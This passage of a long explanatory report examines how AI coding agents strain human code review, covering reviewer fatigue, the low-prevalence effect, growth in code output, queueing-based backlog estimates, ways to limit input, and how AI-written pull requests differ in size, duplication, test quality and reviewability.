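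Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a very large difference. The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even the short one, which covered both flaws. One participant who had received no security instruction admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Others said they lacked the knowledge or assumed somebody else would check security separately.

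However, Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports that Wurzel Gonçalves, an industrial psychologist at the University of Zurich, found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. A checklist may help more when people have no clear idea of what to look for. In the security experiment, everyone with a checklist had already been told what to look for.

Asking reviewers to look for security problems may also make them overlook ordinary bugs. The registration experiment couldn't test this because its code contained no other known faults, but the earlier experiment suggests that it might happen. The holiday code also contained an ordinary logic bug, and nobody who looked again after the security warning reported finding it. Eight people said they had missed the negative number because they took the ordinary bug for the security flaw. A team that adds a reminder about security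 would do well to treat it as an additional review, or give it to a second reviewer, instead of assuming that one reading can cover everything.

### How much is known about fatigue

Mental load depends on the code being reviewed, while fatigue builds up with work, so a tired reviewer might plausibly miss even a simple defect that they would have caught that morning. However, most of the evidence above is about load or attention. Even the drop in attention towards the fifth file came in a change of about 250 lines, and people may have been impatient to finish rather than tired.

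In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, each developer reviewed two large changes in a row, in random order. The main change in the second review was that developers stopped sooner, after an average of 21 minutes instead of 30. They also found fewer defects, an average of 3.0 compared with 3.7. They found them at least as fast, at nearly nine an hour compared with just over seven, even though the lower total looks like fatigue. They also found as many delocalized defects as in the first review.

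Reviewers may usually respond to fatigue by stopping sooner, but boredom or growing familiarity with the editor could have the same effect. Developers who took part in a quiet room at their own company cut their time less than those who took part online, which suggests that motivation played a role. The results also leave out the 37 people who gave up during one of the large reviews, some of whom may have been among the most tired.

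Before starting, the developers reported how many hours they had already worked that day and how fit they felt. Neither was noticeably related to the number of defects they found, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers get worse in the afternoon. It is a weak test, though, because people rate their own fitness imprecisely and the experiment didn't assign anyone to work a long day first.

Half of the developers finished in under 84 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviews that run well past the usual 60 to 90 minute limit. It provides even less about a day of many short reviews, where a person has to learn the background to each change and then drop it for the next. Some reviewers report getting tired within a single pull request. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 101 comments mentioned fatigue or uneven attention, and one developer wrote, "By the time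 I reach the bottom, I'm tired". These comments are good evidence of how reviewing feels, but they don't measure how many defects people miss.

According to a 2019 survey cited by Bacchelli, about 70% of developers spend two to eight hours a week on code review, or at most about an hour and a half per working day. If coding agents turn review into most of someone's job, that person will be working well outside the conditions of these experiments. They would probably miss more defects, but how many more is a guess.

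### When defects become rare

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

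The low-prevalence effect also affects trained people doing real work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists on the same set of breast cancers in two settings. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when these were mixed into normal clinical work, where few patients have cancer, and 12% when half the cases were cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security staff and for drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

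The rarity of each kind of target may be what matters. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* on a game in which players searched airport baggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If code review works the same way, a reviewer who regularly finds small logic errors could still be poor at finding a rare security flaw.

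It isn't certain that reviewers miss rare defects in code the way people miss rare targets in visual search. Visual search usually requires a quick decision about a picture, whereas a code reviewer reasons about what a program will do and can go back to any line before approving. That difference could matter a great deal, because Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses came from hasty responses and that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to mind wandering, which could happen just as easily to someone who has reviewed many pull requests without finding a defect.

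None of the code review experiments described here tested the low-prevalence effect by varying how common defects were. They all used code with at least one planted fault, and the three changes that Baum and colleagues used contained 22 defects, most of them planted. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Baum and colleagues acknowledge that real changes contain fewer defects and suggest studying whether this matters. If the effect applies to code, their yields of 59% and 35% overstate what reviewers would find in ordinary work, though reviewers who know the codebase could do better than people seeing it for the first time.

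The effect would become more important if AI-written code improved, even for reviewers who don't trust AI too much. Suppose that 50 out of 100 pull requests contain one defect each, and reviewers miss 7% of them, as in Wolfe's experiment. Three or four defects get through. If the code improves until only one pull request in 100 has a defect, and reviewers now miss 30%, an average of 0.3 get through. Users are much better off, although review catches a smaller share of the defects. But if the team also starts merging 1,000 pull requests in the time it used to merge 100, an average of three defects get through, nearly as many as before. These miss rates come from people searching images, so the example shows only how the effect would work.

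Psychologists are testing one remedy, which is to add extra targets whose locations the organisers know. A software team could similarly plant defects in some of its pull requests. This would also help the team estimate what share of defects its reviewers find, but the team would need a reliable way to remove the planted defects before merging the code.

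## How fast code output is growing against the hours people have to review it

Developers at some companies now submit about three times as much code as they did a year earlier, while the time available to review it has grown much less. Code output seems to be growing more slowly at a typical company. But a team can face long review delays well before its output triples, because waits lengthen sharply as reviewers approach the limit of what they can read.

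### Growth at Meta and Anthropic

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, the significant lines of code in each diff landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the rise in diffs per developer to coding agents. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the percentage, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. The researchers work at Meta and built the system it uses to merge some low-risk changes without a human reader, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of reviewers.

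Multiplying the two growth rates (2.059 × 1.51) suggests that each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the size figure covers only diffs that people landed, while the volume figure may include others.

Anthropic's figures are more extreme. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The chart shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so 30,000 may describe the busiest days better than the average one. Daily merges grew about sevenfold from May using the 17,000 figure, or twelvefold using 30,000.

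Most of this code comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May. The company's October 2026 stock market filing puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. The same filing states that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had reported a factor of eight for the second quarter. This more than fivefold jump in one quarter roughly fits the growth in merges over the summer, although it sounds implausible. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells coding agents.

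People can't be reading all of this code. The median change in the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues touched 24 lines. If Anthropic's changes averaged only that, 30,000 changes a day would come to 720,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take 2,400 hours, or 1,200 people reviewing for two hours each. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck.

### Growth at other companies

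The best independent evidence is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

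The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis. It gave developers unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues consider the company's gains an upper bound for the industry.

DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, has data from over 400 companies. Its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, a rise of 64%. The title's "nearly doubled" is therefore generous for PR size. Developers also estimated that AI wrote 51.9% of their code, up from 27.4% in DX's first-quarter analysis. Nobody counted the lines, so DX treats these estimates as a guide to how much work people delegate to AI.

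The number of pull requests has grown much less at these companies. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, another DX study found that the median company's pull request throughput rose by about 8% over 16 months, while use of AI tools rose by 65%. Coding takes up about 14% of developers' time, according to the same summary. If so, a tool that made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else would raise output by at most 16% (1 ÷ 0.86). Developers can exceed that limit if they run several agents at once while doing other work, which may partly explain the much larger gains at Meta and Anthropic.

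Combining DX's two growth rates gives about 77% more lines to review at a typical company. This figure is also rough because the studies cover different periods, but it suggests that most of the extra reading comes from longer pull requests.

Reviewers report the same trend. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. For 45%, review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits from that finding. Reviews had become slower for 38% of respondents, but faster for 25%.

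Salesforce seems to have had trouble with much less growth. Appajodu and Boyapati write in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the company's code volume rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer to complete each quarter. The article presents an in-house review tool as the solution, so it too is a company's account of its own product.

### What lines and merges don't measure

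These numbers don't measure how much useful work people got done. An agent can write 200 lines where 50 would do, and a faulty change followed by its revert counts as two merges. Anthropic acknowledges that its eightfold increase in lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Kwa (2026) argues that the same increase still implies that agents more than doubled what a researcher could produce. However, Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is uncertain.

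Targets make the counts even less reliable, because a developer who has to double the number of merged pull requests can split one piece of work into two. A study by He and colleagues looked for such splitting and found little sign of it. Pull requests grew longer, and the number of features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. But the study classified the work by titles and labels, so it couldn't measure how much any of it was worth.

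Teams may be writing more code without merging more of it. CircleCI, which sells automated build and test services, analyzed 28 million runs, according to an O'Reilly article. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its code fell by 7%.

The number of lines still matters to reviewers even if the code is worth little, because someone has to read a wordy function before they can object to it. Line counts are a poor measure of what a team achieves but a reasonable first estimate of how much it has to read. Merge counts are less useful for either purpose. Anthropic's count doesn't show how long the changes were or how many of them a person was supposed to read.

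### How much a team can read

Suppose ten people each review code for two hours a day at 300 lines an hour. Together they can review 6,000 lines a day. If the team produces 5,000 lines a day, they can review all of it and have a sixth of their reviewing time left.

If output grew by Meta's factor of 3.1, to about 15,500 lines a day, the ten reviewers would need about 52 hours a day between them, or more than five hours each. If they stuck to two hours each, they would have to read about 780 lines an hour.

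These assumptions are generous. The best-supported reading speed is 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the team could review only 4,000 lines a day, so it would have been falling behind even before output grew. To keep up after the growth, it would have to spend about 78 hours a day reviewing, which is nearly all of the team's combined working hours.

Two hours a day is also more than most developers spend or want to spend on review. Developers at Google spent a median of 2.6 hours a week. Houck cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. A team with similar habits has some room to review more, but every extra hour comes out of other work.

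Even at DX's slower growth of 77%, the example team would have to read nearly 8,900 lines of code a day, about 50% more than it can manage.

### Why waits lengthen before time runs out

The calculation above uses daily averages, which hide part of the problem. Pull requests don't arrive at regular intervals, and some take much longer to review than others. A reviewer with spare time on Monday can't use it to read pull requests that arrive on Tuesday.

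Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this with two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of pull requests that reach a reviewer each day. The service rate, μ, is the average number that the reviewer could finish in a day if there were always one waiting. Utilisation is λ divided by μ, the share of the available reviewing time that the work takes up. In the simplest model, a single reviewer takes pull requests in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of the reviews vary at random. The average time from opening a pull request to the end of its review is then

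W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Each reviewer in the example can read 600 lines a day, which is ten pull requests of 60 lines. With μ at 10, the model gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Average time until reviewed | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The wait for review depends on spare capacity, μ − λ, which is the rate at which reviewers can handle pull requests minus the rate at which they arrive. The wait doubles when spare capacity halves. A reviewer who gets five more pull requests than usual one day can catch up in a day if they normally have room for five extra. If they have room for only half a pull request a day, catching up takes ten days, and another busy day will probably come first.

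At 5,000 lines a day, each of the ten reviewers gets about 8.3 pull requests a day, and a pull request takes an average of 0.6 days to get through review. If output rises by 14%, that average more than triples, to two days. This may explain how Salesforce could struggle after its code volume grew by only 30%.

Real teams differ from the model in ways that affect how long changes wait. Waits are shorter when several people share one queue, because whoever is free can take the next pull request, and longer when an agent submits 20 changes at once or a few changes are very large. In either case, the queue still has no stable length once changes arrive as fast as reviewers can finish them, or faster.

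Distributing work unevenly can also overload some reviewers while others have time to spare. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports hearing that careful reviewers feel overwhelmed while some colleagues approve anything on which the AI reviewer had no real comments. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the model. If authors send their work to whoever approves fastest, the careful reviewers get some relief, but the code is reviewed less carefully.

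More pull requests raise the arrival rate, while larger ones lower the service rate because each takes longer to read. With Meta's growth, a reviewer in the example would get 12.6 pull requests a day instead of 8.3 and could finish only 4.9 instead of 10. The formula for W would no longer apply because the backlog would keep growing. The ten-person team would fall behind by about 77 pull requests a day and have over 1,500 waiting after four weeks.

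Some projects do have backlogs of that size. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests, according to *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher.

### What a team can do about it

A team keeps up with its reviewing when the two sides of this equation match:

reviewers × hours per day × review rate = lines per day × share of lines read

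In the example, the team can review 10 × 2 × 300 = 6,000 lines, or 39% of the 15,500 it now produces. To close the gap, it has to read faster, read a smaller share of the code, spend more hours reviewing, or produce less. Otherwise, unread code piles up and everyone waits longer.

Letting pull requests wait can't solve a permanent imbalance between code output and review time, though it is reasonable during a busy week. It may even make the imbalance worse. Ronacher points out that many pull requests become too outdated to merge because the rest of the code has changed. Someone then has to update them, and a reviewer may have to read them again.

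Reading faster is the easiest response because nobody has to decide on it or announce it. At Salesforce, the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes. That is plausible, though large AI-written changes may also include a lot of repetitive code that reviewers can safely skim. No study described so far measured how many defects people find at 780 lines an hour, which is nearly four times the speed at which Kemerer and Paulk's developers found just over half of the defects.

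The company that He and colleagues studied handled the growth mostly by letting people skip more reviews. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. So although pull requests per reviewer doubled, the number that people reviewed probably rose by closer to 60% per reviewer.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to a merge, even after He and colleagues controlled for the author, the month and the size of the change. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time may have been spent waiting for someone's attention. The AI-written changes might also have been harder in ways the data didn't capture.

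Adding reviewers can increase the backlog if the new people also write code. After the increase, each member of the example team produces about 1,550 lines a day and reads 600, so an eleventh developer with the same habits would add about 950 unreviewed lines a day. Only someone who spends much more time reviewing than directing agents would reduce the backlog, and new reviewers need time to learn the code before their comments are much use.

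Existing developers could review for longer instead. In a survey by the software outsourcing company BairesDev, cited in Kerner's LeadDev article, 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. But reviewing code for five hours a day would be a very different job from the one most developers have now.

### Limiting what comes in

The remaining option is to limit how much code reaches reviewers. Ronacher argues that once work arrives faster than people can process it, a system must slow the input or reject some of it to keep operating.

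A cap on open pull requests is the most direct way to limit how long they wait for review. The average wait equals the number of open pull requests divided by the number finished each day. If a reviewer finishes 10 a day and agents can't open another while 10 are waiting, the average wait is at most about a day. With a cap of 20, it is at most about two days. The cap also slows the agents when changes get longer, because the reviewer finishes fewer of them each day.

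Whoever asked for the change may still wait just as long, since the request now sits in a list of planned work. But a request goes out of date more slowly than finished code, and the team can drop it without anyone having reviewed any code. People also have to decide which requests matter most, a decision they can avoid when code takes little effort to produce.

Meta limits the daily number of changes from automated sources. Adams and colleagues describe caps of 10 to 2,000 diffs a day for each set of stored instructions that an agent follows, with higher caps for sets with a good safety record. A cap of 2,000 prevents one source from flooding the system, but it would not protect a team of human reviewers.

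The main drawback of a strict limit is lost output. If the example team allowed only the 6,000 lines a day that it can read, it would lose 61% of what its agents could produce and end up with only 20% more output than before. To keep waits down to about a day, it would have to limit output to 5,400 lines a day, 8% more than before. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects to having people read every line because this caps agents' output at the speed of human review.

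That objection is weaker if the excluded code is less valuable than the rest, which it may well be, since a team that has to choose will presumably start with the most useful work. Losing 61% of the lines could then mean a much smaller loss to customers. Competitors who accept more risk could still release more features, and we can't tell from counts of lines or merges whether those features are worth that risk.

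Open-source projects can't control how many people send them code, so they often limit who may contribute. Pi, a project that Ronacher describes, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the maintainers' time with almost no effort on their part, but a capable newcomer has to find another way to earn their trust.

Projects could instead screen the changes themselves. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents and built a model that predicts which ones will take the most effort to review, using simple features such as file types and the size of the change. The 20% of pull requests that the model flagged included 69% of the most demanding ones. A project could send the flagged ones back before anyone spent time on them. However, a change can take a lot of effort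 to review because it is bad or because it solves a difficult problem, and a project that rejected both kinds would lose some of its most valuable contributions.

Asking for smaller pull requests is a milder limit, and it doesn't reduce the total amount of code. It can even increase reviewing time, because the reader has to work out the purpose of each change. If that takes five minutes, a 300-line pull request takes 65 minutes at 300 lines an hour, while five 60-line pull requests take 85. The extra 20 minutes may be worth it if reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes, as they did in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, but a team already short of time has to take them from other work.

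Reviewers would have less to read, with no loss of features, if agents solved the same problems with less code. DX attributes longer pull requests to AI's tendency to write more lines than people do. If that's right, there should be plenty to cut, but DX didn't test the explanation, and the extra length may partly reflect larger pieces of work. A team could find out by asking an agent to shorten a sample of its own pull requests before review and checking how many lines it can remove without changing what the software does.

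## How AI-written code differs for the person reading it

The workload estimates above assume that a line of code takes the same time to check whether a person or an AI wrote it. Many developers think AI-written code is harder to review. They say that agents submit larger changes, write neat code even when the logic is wrong, duplicate existing code, and write tests that accept their own mistakes as correct, and that nobody can explain the code. The evidence is strongest for the claim about tests and weakest for the claim about size. Most of the evidence comes from agents released in 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since.

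### Size depends on the agent and the task

On public GitHub projects, agents' pull requests were about as long as people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. The median was 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people, a difference that could be chance. Agents touched three files, compared with four for people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents touched fewer files, though the difference in the second paper was negligible.

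These averages combine products that differ widely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests that human developers and five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The median human pull request changed 52 lines. Four of the agents had medians between 61 and 96 lines, while Claude Code's median was 495.

That figure comes from only 459 pull requests and may partly reflect how researchers found them. The data come from AIDev, a collection that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They identified other agents' pull requests by account or branch name, but Claude Code's by a line crediting Claude as co-author. That line can also appear on a large piece of work that a developer and Claude did together.

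DX's finding that companies' pull requests grew doesn't contradict this. DX tracked all pull requests over time, including those by people, while the GitHub studies compared agents with people over the same period. Companies may also give agents bigger tasks.

Single functions may be shorter when AI writes them. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) examined almost 800,000 pairs of functions, each with a human version and an AI version written from the same description. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as many branches, though the models included DeepSeek-Coder, which is now several generations old. Some of the extra human code probably handles special cases that the description didn't mention, so shorter isn't always better. The study advises reviewers to check AI-written code for missing validation, among other faults, but missing code is hard to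 notice.

### Neat code can still be wrong

Suppose the online shop's payment service sometimes fails to reply in time, and a developer asks an agent to make the checkout try again. The agent writes this function:

```python
def charge_with_retry(card, amount, attempts=3):
    """Charge the card, retrying if the payment service times out."""
    for attempt in range(attempts):
        try:
            return payments.charge(card, amount)
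        except Timeout:
            log.warning("Payment timed out on attempt %d", attempt + 1)
    raise PaymentFailed(f"No response after {attempts} attempts")
```

The names are clear, the description matches the code, and the function logs every failure. But a timeout means only that no reply arrived. The service may have charged the customer before the connection broke, so retrying could make them pay three times for one order. The usual fix is to send the same reference number with each attempt so that the service can ignore repeats. No line here looks wrong, and a reviewer who checks only that the code matches its description will approve it.

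People write this bug too. The concern about AI is that an agent can write polished code around a bad assumption, where a hurried person would often leave signs such as clumsy names or half-finished comments. That seems plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers rely on such signs.

It isn't clear that AI-written code is neater than human code. Kraishan found that OpenAI's Codex added fewer overly long lines and "to do" notes than people did, while most of the other agents were close to the human level. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found more than three times as many readability problems in AI-written pull requests as in human ones. Both findings could be right, because CodeRabbit says AI-written code often looks consistent but breaks the project's conventions.

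There is better evidence that code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. About half of the patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests were not good enough to merge, even after an adjustment for how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers objected to some patches because of their style, and to others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Unlike a human author, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

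METR based its adjustment on human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. They lacked the usual automatic checks, but the result suggests that approval depends a good deal on who reviews the change.

### Duplicated code doesn't show in the pull request

An agent may write a new function when the codebase already has one that does the same job. Developers then have to fix any bug in both places, and may not know that the second copy exists.

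Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how closely new functions resembled existing ones. They used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the function does. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when the functions are very similar. A pull request's score is the highest value for any pairing of a new function f with an existing function g:

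score = max cos(v(f), v(g))

In 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The pull requests come from AIDev, so the agents date from 2025.

The gap is large, but the score is an imperfect measure of duplication. The score is a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of functions compared, so agents would score higher if they added more functions per pull request. Two functions can also look alike because they follow a common pattern. The title's claim of "more code" has little support, since agents added an average of 23.8 lines and people added 23.0.

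*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (September 2026) tested agents on a series of requests in the same codebase. The agents looked at nearly all the relevant code they had written earlier, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1% as the work went on. So they duplicated code even after finding the original. The test did not compare agents with people, who also duplicate code.

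A reviewer can easily miss duplicated code because the pull request shows only the new copy. If the shop already had a safe function for retrying payments, the agent's change wouldn't show it. Reviewers don't seem to look beyond the change any more often when an agent wrote the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that 6.5% of the comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, with no robust difference from human pull requests. The method missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher for both kinds of pull request.

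Huang and colleagues also found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than in comments on people's. They suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant. But a calm comment can still be thorough, and reviewers may be less angry because they see little point in getting angry with a program.

### Tests can repeat the code's mistake

The agent that wrote the payment function would normally write a test for it as well. The test might use a fake payment service that times out once and then reports success, and check that the function returns the success. The test would pass, but the fake service never takes money on the first attempt, because the agent assumed in both the function and the test that a timeout means no charge.

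Code and tests can agree because both come from the same misunderstanding, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls a common-mode failure. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect. They had five models solve programming tasks, kept faulty solutions, and asked for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before it.

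Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately chosen ones that were hard to expose. The models were also small or cheap ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Other work points the same way:

- In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.
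- In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), AI-written tests found at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

People also bring their own misunderstandings to the tests they write, but these experiments don't show how often. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which analysed more than 200,000 files, found that agents' tests were about as strict as people's and far more likely to cover cases such as zero or a missing value. The agents' tests were also more likely to give different results from one run to the next. But strictness doesn't help if the expected answer, such as a delivery charge, is wrong.

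Newer agents still have trouble finding their own errors. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by having them build a feature and then extend it in stages without feedback. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages but completing only 49.3% of the features. A reviewer between stages could have caught some of these errors, but the agents' own tests would have been little help because they rarely checked earlier stages.

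### There may be no author who can explain a choice

A reviewer with doubts about the payment function could ask a human author what happens if the first charge went through. Someone who wrote the code line by line would probably know whether they had thought of that, but a developer who asked an agent for the function may never have considered it. The agent can produce an explanation, but the reviewer can't easily tell whether it is the real reason for the choice or only a convincing one.

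Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause a review | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| They would block approval if they couldn't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what most often convinces them | 28.5% | 55.2% |

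The last row suggests that reviewers know they can't rely on the author's understanding, so they try to understand the code themselves. That takes time, and they have less of it as output grows. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. But the survey recorded what reviewers say they do, and they may be less strict in practice.

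### Why studies of quality disagree

Reviewers would have more to find if AI-written code contained more defects. Three studies of pull requests seem to give contradictory answers.

| Study | Pull requests | Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 617 from one project, 2025 | Average similarity to the closest existing function | 0.287 | 0.153 |
| Kraishan | 8,933 from December 2024 to July 2025 | Share with at least one security smell | 2.9% | 4.6% |
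| Kraishan | 26,283 merged in the same study | Share reverted within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| CodeRabbit | 470, published December 2025 | Issues per pull request | 10.83 | 6.45 |

The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. A duplicated function isn't a security problem and rarely gives anyone a reason to revert a change within 90 days. Kraishan's security smells are patterns in code that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into a program. A search for these patterns would find nothing wrong with the payment function.

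CodeRabbit counted issues with its own tool, which it sells as a solution to the problem. It counted them per pull request, not per line, so if the AI-written changes were 1.7 times as long, their length alone could explain the whole difference. The post doesn't compare lengths, but in Kraishan's data all five agents had longer median pull requests than people did. CodeRabbit also presumed that a pull request was human-written if it showed no sign of AI. Any mistakes there probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

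Differences in length distort Kraishan's results in both directions. Claude Code's pull requests were the most likely to contain a security smell, at 9.5%, but they were also more than nine times as long as people's. Claude Code did best on follow-up work, which Kraishan measured by counting later commits to the most-changed file and dividing by the length of the original change. The medians were 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. At median lengths of 495 and 52 lines, those rates correspond to roughly 2.5 and 2.8 commits, so nearly all of the tenfold advantage comes from dividing by length. This weakens the finding that no agent needed more follow-up work per line than people.

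Revert rates also leave out the bad code that reviewers had already removed, because only merged changes can be reverted. Projects merged 43% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, compared with 76% of people's. Copilot's revert rate of 12.5% was close to the human rate, but it might have been higher if reviewers had accepted more of its pull requests. Codex provides the strongest evidence in the agents' favor. Projects merged 83% of its pull requests and later reverted them at only about half the human rate, though developers may have given Codex easier tasks.

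Codex also wrote 59% of the agents' pull requests that Kraishan checked for security smells, so the 2.9% largely describes one product from the first half of 2025. None of these counts covers an agent released in 2026, so they can't be used to judge whether current agents write better or worse code than people. They do show that "AI-written" was already too broad a category to predict quality.

### Knowing that AI wrote the code changes little

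Reviewers could make up for some of these problems by reading AI-written code more carefully. To test whether they do, researchers have shown people the same code with and without a label saying that AI wrote it or helped write it.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code in October and November 2025. The description included a sentence on whether the author had used AI. This sentence made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left, though some may not have noticed it. They rated the same code more highly when the author was a "Principal Engineer" rather than a "Level 1 Engineer". If that also happens in real reviews, reviewers may be too lenient with AI-written code that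 a senior developer submits.

Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. But almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Among the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code. The penalty may disappear as AI use becomes normal, and any extra caution in review could disappear with it.

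In an eye-tracking experiment, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*) showed 32 practitioners four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for a more complex one. The jumps their eyes made across the code stayed the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that participants read no more thoroughly.

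That conclusion is debatable. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, more review time was associated with more defects found, so spending 60% more time could be valuable. But the labels highlighted the passage and included the prompt, which may have attracted attention regardless of any distrust of AI. Fourteen participants checked the code against the prompt or used the prompt to understand the code. For the payment function, a reviewer could see from the prompt that somebody had asked for retries, but not whether anybody had thought about double charges.

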